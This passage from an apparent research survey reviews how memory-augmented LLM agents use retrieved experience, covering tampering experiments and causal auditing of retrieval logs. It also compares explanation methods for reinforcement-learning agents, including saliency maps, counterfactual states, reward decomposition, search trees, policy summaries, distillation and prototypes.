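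In this simple case, the difference in value between two memories can still be known, so the log may be enough to rank them even when it isn't enough to tell whether either one helps. The exact conditions of the proof also don't hold for MemRL when its similarity threshold leaves it with fewer memories than usual. But Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log determined the value of any memory. On one set of questions, varying the number of retrieved memories and sometimes including rarely used ones raised the share of determined values from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

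Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Memory Policy* that if an agent never retrieves a memory, the memory's estimated effect is near zero even if it would be useful. This problem affected 54% and 67% of the memories that the agent needed to answer correctly on two benchmarks of long conversations. To fix this, they reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories, so that each one gets tested.

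### What happens when someone tampers with the memory

A more direct way to test whether an agent uses its memories is to change them and see whether its behaviour changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), with four agent frameworks, 13 language models and nine environments, from mathematics problems to online shopping.

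Agents can retrieve raw experience, which is step-by-step records of earlier attempts, or condensed experience, which is short lessons that a model has drawn from such records. One such lesson is to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give a single agent both kinds, while ReasoningBank provides only lessons. G-Memory serves a team of agents and provides lessons along with two sets of trajectories, one that the researchers collected beforehand and one that the agents recorded.

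| Change | What Zhao and colleagues did | Kind of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Deleted the text but kept the heading above it | Both |
| Shuffle | Put the steps of a trajectory in random order | Raw |
| Corrupt | Damaged key words in a lesson | Condensed |
| Irrelevant | Substituted material unrelated to the task | Both |
| Filler | Replaced a lesson with meaningless symbols | Condensed |

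The researchers count an agent as faithful to an experience if changing that experience clearly changes the agent's behaviour. In practice, they measure behaviour mainly by how often the agent completes its task.

The clearest results come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Zhao and colleagues used 134 of these tasks. The table shows some of the results for G-Memory.

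| Language model | Change to the memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own trajectories emptied | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Collected trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Agents' own trajectories shuffled | 47.0% |

The Qwen3 agents solved one fewer of the 134 tasks when all the lessons were replaced with symbols, and 41 fewer when they were given irrelevant trajectories. The agents therefore do read the trajectories, but the drop of 41 probably overstates how much the original ones had helped, because an irrelevant trajectory can mislead an agent as well as deprive it of good advice. Emptying the trajectories is a cleaner test because it adds nothing misleading. In ExpeL, emptying the trajectories also sharply reduced performance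 on most tasks, so good trajectories do help.

ReasoningBank contains no trajectories, which rules out the possibility that the lessons had little effect because trajectories overshadowed them. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on simulated websites, removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of site. But replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from a block of advice in its prompt, more or less regardless of what the advice is.

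The corruption test is weaker evidence than the others. In the published example, it replaces a few words with error markers but leaves most of the advice readable, so an agent could still follow it and do just as well. The irrelevant and symbol-filled versions don't have this weakness.

Across six Qwen3 models of increasing size, larger models completed more tasks but still showed little sensitivity to changes in the lessons. The same contrast between trajectories and lessons appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study did not include MemRL, whose memories are summaries of single attempts and so fall somewhere between trajectories and lessons. We can't tell from these results how closely MemRL's model follows them.

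### The exception in question answering

Trajectories mattered much less for answering factual questions. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, two collections of questions that require combining several facts. The scores are for Qwen3-32B.

| Change | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 |
| Trajectories emptied | 65 | 43 |
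| Trajectories shuffled | 63 | 46 |
| Trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 37 to 41 or 42 on Musique when the researchers tampered with its trajectories. An auditor who read the log for one of these questions would see a similar question with a correct answer, which seems a sensible precedent but probably made little difference to the result.

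### Why agents may neglect the lessons

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The simplest is that the model already has enough knowledge to answer the factual questions, so experience adds little there.

The lessons are also often too vague or don't fit the task. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Some lessons distracted the agent from its goal, some led it to rely on wrong assumptions about a page, and others made it jump to conclusions. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for between 62% and 79% of these failures, depending on the site. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, half the failures on map tasks came from jumping to conclusions.

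In one case, the user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent recalled a lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It reported $2,126.32 and failed the task. When run without lessons, the agent opened the details of a different order and correctly reported $365.42.

Such cases are some evidence against the idea that agents ignore condensed lessons, because this agent cited the lesson and followed it. Lessons may help on some tasks and hurt on others, and these effects may roughly cancel out in the overall score.

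The third explanation is that the model favours what it has just seen and done over anything it retrieves. To test this, Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL's prompt into instructions, lessons, trajectories and the record of the current task, then estimated how strongly each part influenced the output. Their method starts from an attention matrix *A*, which describes how much each piece of text draws on every other piece, and computes

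$$\text{IG} = A^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right| ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the output, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A connection gets a high score if it is strong and a small change in it would noticeably affect the prediction. Because this takes too much memory for long prompts, they used a cheaper approximation based on the gradients of the words' vectors.

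In five Qwen3 models, the lessons scored low throughout the network and the trajectories scored moderately, while the record of the current task scored highest in the later layers. These scores fit the results of the tampering. But when Zhao and colleagues emptied the lessons, the empty section's score rose, at least in the earlier layers, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is using helpful information from that section.

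The analysis also covered only the prompt before the agent's final action. Suppose a lesson leads the agent to search the kitchen instead of the bedroom at the first step. By the last step, the record of the current task describes a kitchen, and the model can rely on that record without using the lesson again. The analysis would attribute the final action to the record of the current task, although the agent would not have entered the kitchen without the lesson.

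### What success rates can miss

Success rates can also miss a memory's effect on an agent's actions. An agent might take an apple from the fridge when it has a certain memory and from the table when it doesn't. If both attempts succeed, the success rate stays the same.

Overall scores can also hide changes in which tasks succeed. If, out of 100 tasks, a lesson turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the total stays the same even though the lesson changed 20 outcomes. Researchers could detect this by counting the tasks whose outcome changed or by comparing the agent's actions step by step. The step-by-step comparison would also require comparing repeated runs with the same memory, because some models vary their answers at random. Low sensitivity in Zhao and colleagues' tests therefore shows that lessons add little to average performance, but it is weaker evidence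 that agents ignore them.

The results for trajectories have the opposite limitation. A large drop in success shows that the agent depends on its trajectories as a group, but not which trajectory mattered or at which step. An agent might need an example to plan its search for a mug but not to put the mug in the sink.

A follow-up study, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent decide when to consult its memory. The model writes a special marker to request past experience, and otherwise acts without it. Some models rarely requested it. With ReasoningBank in ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 requests per task and Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17. Most requests came at the first step, and later ones often followed a failed search for an object.

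The researchers then let the agent keep requesting lessons but returned nothing. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success in ALFWorld fell from 91.8% to 86.6%. Since ReasoningBank contains only condensed lessons, this drop shows that such lessons can matter when an agent looks for help. Supplying them at random moments instead gave an even lower success rate, 84.3%. Requests also make the log more informative, because they record when the model sought advice, though not whether it followed it.

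### How closely agents copy what they retrieve

Other studies have found that agents follow their memories too closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that writes code to query medical records, one that plans a car's path and one that detects network attacks. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience following".

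The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since an agent with no memory might produce equally similar outputs, as Grachev and colleagues' robot models did. An experiment with the driving agent, which retrieves one past case at a time, gives stronger evidence that the stored paths affect its driving. Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same cases but replaced the agent's own paths with the correct ones. At first, the agent drove better under every method of choosing what to store.

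Copying can spread mistakes. The driving agent succeeded in 32.5% of cases when it stored every attempt, 40.5% when it kept a fixed set of 180 expert examples, and 50.9% when it stored only attempts that came close enough to the correct answer. An agent that stores everything can retrieve a bad path, imitate it and then store the imitation. Similar past cases might then look like independent support for a decision when most of them descend from one original error.

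Even an accurate memory can hurt an agent's performance if it comes from the wrong kind of task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. It retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it word for word and scored −100. An agent without memory solved the same task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports comparable failures in programming, where memories that were only superficially similar led agents to wrong assumptions, and memories of checking code made them too confident in shallow checks.

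The agent's own notes can go out of date in the same way. In a puzzle game discussed in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the horizontal controls switch direction between levels. In all three runs with Opus 5, the agent carried the direction from one level into the next, where it was wrong. The record of the earlier level could not have revealed the problem, because the note was true there.

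Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured harmful copying before it showed up in success rates. They examined cases where an agent had retrieved a skill from a similar task that needed a different tool. Just before the model named a tool, they compared its highest score for a wrong tool with its highest score for an acceptable response, which could be the right tool or no tool. If the wrong tool's score is higher by *x*, the model assigns it $e^x$ times the probability of the acceptable response.

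Without memory, the average difference was 7.31, so the model already favoured the wrong tool by more than a thousand to one. With two retrieved skills, the difference rose to 10.71, multiplying the odds of the wrong tool over the acceptable response by about 30. In a typical case, the model would have chosen wrongly with or without the skills, so an auditor would usually have been wrong to blame them for the mistake. Counting wrong choices would also have missed most of the memory's effect.

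When Lin and colleagues added notes on when each skill should not be used, the difference fell to 2.26. They then kept the prompt unchanged but stopped the model from attending to those notes as it chose a tool. In Qwen3-8B, the preference for the wrong tool rose by 3.45, while blocking random passages of the same length had no comparable effect. This links the notes to the choice of tool much more directly than a success rate can. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the preference rose by only 0.27.

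An agent can also use a memory without its action resembling that memory, so resemblance is an unreliable guide to whether the memory was used. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can use a retrieved episode for a purpose it didn't originally serve. A model that retrieves "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even if it learned the sentence to answer a question about Plato's pupils. Similarly, an agent might retrieve a trip to the kitchen to find a knife it passed on the way, and its route could look nothing like the stored one even though it relied completely on the memory.

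### What an auditor can conclude from the log

A log of retrieved memories shows what the model was given. If the log also records the similarities and utilities at the time of retrieval, an auditor can work out why the program selected those memories and not others. MemRL's utilities need to be recorded at that time because they change after every task. An auditor can also check whether a memory was wrong, out of date or about a different kind of task, any of which would be a good reason to investigate further.

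The auditor can't conclude from the log alone that a memory caused the action, unless the agent executes the stored action, as Yang and colleagues' agent does in critical states. A memory that is absent from the latest prompt may still have influenced the action through an earlier step whose results remain there. If the model mentions a memory in its reasoning, as in the refund case, that is stronger evidence than retrieval alone, but the stated reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

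To establish a cause, the auditor needs the same deletion test as for the racing planner, in which the decision runs again without the memory. If *R* is the set of retrieved memories, the effect of memory *m* on the probability of action *a* is

$$p(a \mid s, R) - p(a \mid s, R \setminus \{m\}),$$

where $R \setminus \{m\}$ means the same set without *m*. *MeClear* (2026) uses a version of this test that measures task performance. It keeps the other retrieved memories fixed, since a new search might fill the gap with another memory and confuse the comparison.

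Here too, removing a single memory can hide its influence if another memory contains the same fact. *MemCredit* (2026) therefore measures a memory's effect with different selections of the other memories present, and *MeClear* averages that effect over many such selections.

These tests are practical only if the log contains the full prompt, the exact model version and its settings, and the auditor can still run that model. Because the model may answer differently each time, the auditor also has to repeat each run or read the model's probabilities directly. To test a decision late in a task, the auditor has to rerun the task from the step at which the memory first entered the prompt, not just the last step. This may no longer be possible in a live environment.

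## How retrieval compares with other explanations of reinforcement learning

Deleting a memory and rerunning the decision can show whether the memory mattered, but not which part of the camera picture mattered, which rewards the agent expected, or how the agent behaves on the rest of the track. Other kinds of explanation address those questions, and they are easiest to compare on a single decision.

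In the earlier example, the racing car came to a gentle bend with three memories on its shortlist: a left turn scored 4.1, driving straight scored 6.3 and a right turn scored 5.0. It drove straight. Most of the other methods explain agents that decide with a neural network, so suppose that a network drives the car, gives the three actions those same values and also drives straight. All the outputs described for this car are invented for illustration.

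### Which parts of the picture mattered

One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the picture, measure how much the network's action scores change, and repeat this across the whole picture. Some other methods use the network's gradients to measure how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, and others pass the final score back through the layers and divide it among the pixels.

For the car, the map might be brightest along the inside edge of the road, with a fainter patch on a grandstand. It wouldn't show why the car drove straight instead of turning right. A viewer who decided that the car was watching the edge in order to cut the corner would be adding a reason that isn't in the map.

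*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers draw conclusions about agents from saliency maps. It found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen then formed three hypotheses of their own from saliency maps and tested them by changing the game.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap sideways, the pattern changed, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. But measurements showed almost no relationship between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, and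 moving the enemies closer made almost no difference to their salience.

The displayed score in Amidar was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, which changed how much reward the agent earned but barely changed the saliency maps. This result is more mixed than the other two, because the map correctly marked the score as important to the agent, but its brightness didn't indicate how much a given change would reduce the agent's reward. The three tests show that an obvious reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but they are too few to establish how many of the 46 published claims are wrong.

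More recent work tests predictions made from the maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the four algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, while the others had about 20%. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the agents with 60% lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, and the agents with 20% played as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display did not harm any agent's play. The equivalent test for the car would be to repaint the grandstand and see whether the steering changes.

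Tests that alter individual pixels also need care. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that the tests' results depend on the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. Saliency maps may also be of little use to people who don't build agents. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people who saw the maps did no better than chance.

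### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual state is an altered situation in which the agent would have acted differently. The planner's shortlist shows why the planner chose to drive straight on this bend rather than turn right, while a counterfactual state shows how the bend would have to differ for the car to turn right. Saulières notes that this type of explanation is under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

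*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates such states with a neural network. It sorts an agent's past frames by the action the agent took in each, then trains the network to turn a frame from one group into a realistic frame from another while changing as little as possible. For the car, the network might redraw the camera picture with the road curving more sharply to the right.

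However, the agent may not take the intended action when shown the new picture. In tests on three Ms. Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, the agents took that action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. An engineer can catch these failures by running the agent on the picture. The agents also normally see four successive frames, whereas the program generates one and repeats it four times. That removes all motion, so the picture couldn't show a car drifting towards the edge of the road.

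Huber and colleagues tested the pictures on 81 people, who had to pick out the object that mattered most to each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. People who saw the new pictures answered correctly for an average of 1.65 of the three agents, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no counterfactuals. But they were no better at choosing which agent should play on their behalf when the goal was to score more points or survive longer. People who saw pictures from the earlier method averaged 1.18 correct answers, even though at least 72% of those pictures failed to make the agent take the intended action. These people may have learned mainly from noticing which objects the program altered, whether or not the alteration would have changed the agent's action.

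Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a counterfactual state that the agent could actually reach. Their program tries out sequences of actions in a simulator, starting from the present state, and looks for states in which the agent would choose the other action. It gives each sequence *x* a cost

$$L(x) = \alpha R(x) + \beta F(x) + \gamma S(x),$$

where *R* is the length of the sequence, *F* is high if the agent would be unlikely to take those actions, and *S* is high if the sequence often fails to produce the desired choice. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part, and the program returns the state with the lowest cost. For the car, the answer might be that it would turn right two steps later, once it had moved closer to the left edge.

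In two grid worlds, every state that RACCER returned led to the desired action. RACCER found no such state in 19% to 25% of cases, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take that action. Huber and colleagues' method always produced an answer, but the agent took the desired action in only 46% to 58% of cases.

Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether people could predict an agent's next action, which researchers rarely do. After studying ten explained decisions for each of two agents, 121 people predicted the agents' actions in new states. They were right 76.2% of the time with explanations from RACCER and 70.9% with those from GANterfactual-RL. Nobody did the task without explanations, so we don't know how much either method helped.

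### Which rewards the agent expected, and when

The scores 6.3, 5.0 and 4.1 show that driving straight won, but not what was wrong with turning. Reward decomposition divides each score into the separate rewards that make it up. The designer trains a network with one output for each type of reward *c*, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

For the car, the parts might look like this:

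| Action | Expected reward for progress | Expected penalty for leaving the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6.9 | −2.8 | 4.1 |
| Straight | 7.0 | −0.7 | 6.3 |
| Right | 5.4 | −0.4 | 5.0 |

Turning left would be almost as fast as driving straight but much riskier, while turning right would be safe but slow. The explanation is faithful in that it shows the numbers for speed and risk that the agent adds up to make its choice. But these numbers are estimates, so if the network underestimates a danger, the table will make the action look safer than it is.

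*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies that tested charts of these numbers. In one, 127 people judged drivers on a simulated highway, and in the other, 159 people judged Pac-Man agents. Participants were asked which of two rewards an agent prioritised, and the charts improved their answers in both studies. One of the drivers earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 44% of the time with charts of randomly sampled moments, compared with 18% when they watched videos of such moments. As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task may have suited the charts too well, since the charts nearly display the answer.

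A score can also be split by when the reward is expected. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, retrain an agent's network to forecast the reward at each of the next *N* steps, plus one total for everything after that. These outputs add up to the usual value. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount rate of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The forecast is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down. This shows that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. For the car, the forecast might show that turning right costs reward for three steps and makes no difference after that.

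The retrained agents played at least as well as the originals, scoring 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. But the forecast explains the retrained agent, which may not always act like the original. People also found such forecasts much less helpful than retrieved clips for identifying an agent's goal.

The racing planner's recordings also list rewards step by step, but each list describes a single past run. A forecast is the network's estimate of the average rewards from its own future behaviour. If the network is accurate, this is closer to what a person wants to know.

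### Reading a planner's search tree

Agents that plan with a model of the world predict future states as well as rewards. For each possible action, such an agent predicts the state that would follow, and it repeats this for a few steps. The resulting search tree is the calculation behind the decision, so a person can check it one prediction at a time. For the car, one branch might show it one metre from the edge after driving straight, and another three metres away after turning right. If a branch showed the car passing through a barrier, the person would know that the model was wrong.

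Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, tried this with an agent for a strategy game. The agent plans two moves ahead, and its tree for a single decision can contain 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 predicted outcomes. Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours examining 13 games the agent had lost. They focused on decisions just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply, and on decisions where its estimates varied widely between actions.

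They found several serious errors in the learned model. In one predicted state, a damaged base had regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, a player had troops on the field but no building that could produce them. These errors are easy to recognise once someone finds the right branch. However, Lam and colleagues tested only experts who knew the system, and had no comparison group.

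The racing planner would never show such impossibilities, because it looks ahead using recordings of real driving. Its typical error is to use a recording from a different situation with a similar code, so the recording is accurate but may not apply. A search tree starts from the present situation but may wrongly predict what follows.

### Moments that summarise a policy

The explanations so far mostly cover one decision at a time, whereas a policy summary shows a few moments that together give an idea of how the agent behaves. Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS, which runs the agent many times and picks the states where the choice of action matters most. In the highway task, they measured how much the choice matters by the gap in value between the best and worst actions. In Pac-Man, where some actions are redundant, they used the gap between the best and second-best.

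At the gentle bend, the gap between driving straight and turning left is only 6.3 − 4.1 = 2.2. At a hairpin, braking might be worth 5 and accelerating −7, a gap of 12. The summary would show the hairpin and probably leave out the bend, so it wouldn't help someone understand the car's choice at the bend.

Selecting important moments helped people in the Pac-Man study but not in the highway study. When a Pac-Man agent preferred eating blue ghosts, people judged its priorities correctly about 30% of the time after watching videos of important moments, compared with 12% after watching randomly sampled ones. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway agents may not have behaved differently enough for the selection to matter.

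A summary can also miss the moments an engineer needs to see, because HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own values. If those values don't reflect the danger of a bend, they will be similar for all the actions and HIGHLIGHTS will rate the bend as unimportant. The selected moments can also be repetitive. When Gajcin and Dusparic used HIGHLIGHTS to pick states for their study, most of the states called for the same action, so they had to modify the method.

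### Simpler copies of the agent

Distillation explains a whole policy by training a simpler model to imitate it. This model might be a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, or a formula that adds up a few weighted features. For the car, the model might be the rule "drive straight unless the road bends by more than 15 degrees". Saulières lists 34 works that build such a model, and half of them use decision trees.

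A rule taken from a decision tree trained to imitate an agent may describe the tree but not the agent. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such trees chose the same action as the agents they imitated, using 10,000 states from each game. Trees up to ten questions deep agreed with the agent in 45% of states in Pong and 31% in Seaquest. Allowing more questions improved agreement by less than three percentage points. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and the trees used features extracted from the games instead of the images the agents saw. Other trees may do better, but these results show that presenting a tree as an explanation without its rate of agreement would be misleading.

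Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, try to make the copy most accurate where mistakes are most costly. If π is the original policy and $\pi_c$ the copy, they train the copy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi_c(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big] - \eta \sum_{s,a}\big(\pi_c(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2 .$$

The first part uses the advantage *A* to penalise actions that would lose a lot of reward. The second part penalises any difference from the original, weighted by η. In a balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent, the combination performed better and more consistently than imitation alone.

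Dispoto and colleagues also distilled an agent that trades a financial asset, and found that it largely followed a simple rule: buy when the volume buyers want at their best price exceeds the volume sellers offer at theirs, and otherwise bet that the price will fall. Retrieved trades would have included examples of this rule, but a person would have had to work out the rule from them. Dispoto and colleagues compare the profits of the copy and the original but don't say how often the two made the same trade. The simulation also left out transaction costs, and the rule might not have been profitable with them included.

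### Prototypes in place of a full memory

ProtoX is the closest of these methods to retrieval, because it also explains an action by similarity to past moments. It compares every situation with the same few representative cases, called prototypes, instead of searching a large memory. Ragodos and colleagues train it to imitate an agent using 30,000 recorded states and actions. During training, the program regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest real frame, so a person can look at it.

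An encoder turns the present state into a vector *h*. Each prototype has a vector $p_k$ and a weight $w_k^a$ for each action *a*. The evidence for an action is

$$e^a = \sum_k w_k^a \, e^{-0.05\,\lVert h-p_k\rVert},$$

and ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence. Suppose the car's view is at distance 10 from a prototype of a gentle bend, which supports driving straight, and at distance 40 from a sharp right-hand bend, which supports turning right. If both weights are 10, the evidence is 6.1 for driving straight and 1.4 for turning right. In the racing planner, the similarity of a memory decides only whether it makes the shortlist. In ProtoX, it directly affects the choice of action.

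ProtoX chose the same action as the original agent in 93% to 96% of states across Pong, Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario Bros., using 12 to 42 prototypes. A person could look through all of these prototypes in a few minutes, but not the planner's 40,000 steps. When the agent switched from one action to another, which is often when its behaviour most needs explaining, agreement was 84% to 94%, and it was lower than the overall figure in three of the four tests.

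Ragodos and colleagues give an example of how prototypes might reveal a fault in an agent. They trained an agent that never jumped in Super Mario Bros. and always died when it met the first enemy. ProtoX matched that moment to a prototype from the start of the level, and an importance map showed that the match depended mainly on the sky. They conclude that the agent was using only the sky. But the map describes ProtoX's encoder, which had to imitate an agent that never jumped and so had little need to detect the enemy. The agent itself may have detected the enemy and learned the wrong response.

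Prototypes, which show what the agent typically did, also leave out the rewards that followed and the failed attempts at other actions. In Seaquest, some prototypes showed the agent firing at nothing, because it had learned to shoot before enemies came into view. Someone who didn't know the game would find these baffling. Ragodos and colleagues didn't test the prototypes on users.

### The methods side by side

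In the table, an explanation is faithful by construction if it displays the quantities that the agent itself used to decide.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Faithful by construction? | One decision or whole policy? | Needs a special agent? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in retrieval | Which stored case supplied the action, and what did it beat? | Yes, but not for the encoder | One decision | Yes | The algorithm allows an exact trace; the racing planner has had no user study |
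| Post-hoc retrieved clips | How does the agent tend to behave here? | No | One decision | No | Best of four explanations for identifying goals, as Towers and colleagues found |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the picture mattered? | No | One decision, unless averaged | No | Beylier and colleagues matched the maps to the harm from recoloured bricks |
| Counterfactual state | What change would have led to another action? | No, but running the agent can check it | One decision | No, though RACCER needs a simulator | 76.2% correct predictions for Gajcin and Dusparic, against 70.9% with a rival method |
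| Reward decomposition | Which rewards favoured the action? | Yes | One decision | Yes | Better answers in both studies by Septon and colleagues |
| Reward forecast | When does the agent expect its rewards? | Yes, for the retrained agent | One decision | Yes, or retraining | Atari scores as high as the originals for Towers and colleagues |
| Search tree | What did the agent predict would happen? | Yes | One decision | Yes, one that plans with a model | Five experts found errors for Lam and colleagues |
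| Policy summary | What does the agent do when the choice matters most? | Shows real behaviour, but not its reasons | Whole policy, from a sample | No, but HIGHLIGHTS needs action values | Helped in one of two studies by Septon and colleagues |
| Distillation | What simple rule acts like the agent? | No | Whole policy | No | A one-line trading rule from Dispoto and colleagues |
| Prototypes | Which typical cases does this resemble? | No, when a copy supplies them | Both | No | 93% to 96% agreement for Ragodos and colleagues |

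The entries under "best evidence" measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Huber and colleagues roughly compare results from similar studies of how well people understood agents. People earned about 60% of the possible points with reward decomposition and 37% with saliency maps. With Huber and colleagues' own counterfactual pictures, people averaged 1.65 points out of 3, or 55%. The agents, questions and participants differed between studies, and none of the studies included retrieved cases.

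### When to use retrieval, and what to pair it with

Retrieval is the better choice when the agent copies a stored action and someone wants to investigate a particular decision, such as the last one before a car left the road. If a bad recording caused that decision, an engineer can delete it and immediately see what the car would do instead. A saliency map or reward chart may reveal a fault in a network, but fixing the fault usually requires more training. Retrieval also shows moments that actually happened, whereas a generated picture may show a situation that could never occur.

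Retrieval is worse for finding out which features mattered, what the agent will do in unfamiliar places, or whether an action missing from the memory would have been better. It is also weaker when a network makes the decision. Retrieved clips can then give a useful impression of the agent's habits, but reward decomposition explains much better why the agent chose one action over another, if the designers built the agent to support it.

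Other methods could fill some of these gaps for the racing planner. To find out which features mattered, an engineer could blur one patch of the camera picture at a time and record when the planner retrieves a different memory. The resulting saliency map would include the effect of the encoder. It would still depend on how the engineer altered the picture, but each bright patch would mark a place where the alteration changed the retrieval. The engineer could also search for the smallest change to the encoder's output that leads to a different action, which would provide a counterfactual explanation.

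Reward decomposition would be even easier to add. A return is a sum of rewards, so if the recordings list progress and penalties separately, the program can split each memory's score into the two without retraining. The viewer could then see whether the right turn scored 5.0 because the car slowed down or because it later slid off the track.

To explain the whole policy, HIGHLIGHTS could select decisions with a large gap between the best and worst scores on the shortlist, and the display could show the full shortlist for each decision. A small set of prototypes could give an overview of the memory, as long as the display made clear that the planner hadn't used them to decide. None of this would show which early pictures shaped the encoder. That would require training-data attribution.

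However, more explanations don't necessarily lead to better understanding. In both of Septon and colleagues' studies, people who saw reward charts for important moments did not do significantly better overall than people who saw them for randomly sampled moments. Dividing the scores on the shortlist is probably the best addition to try first, because it needs no new model and adds only a few numbers to a display people would already be reading.
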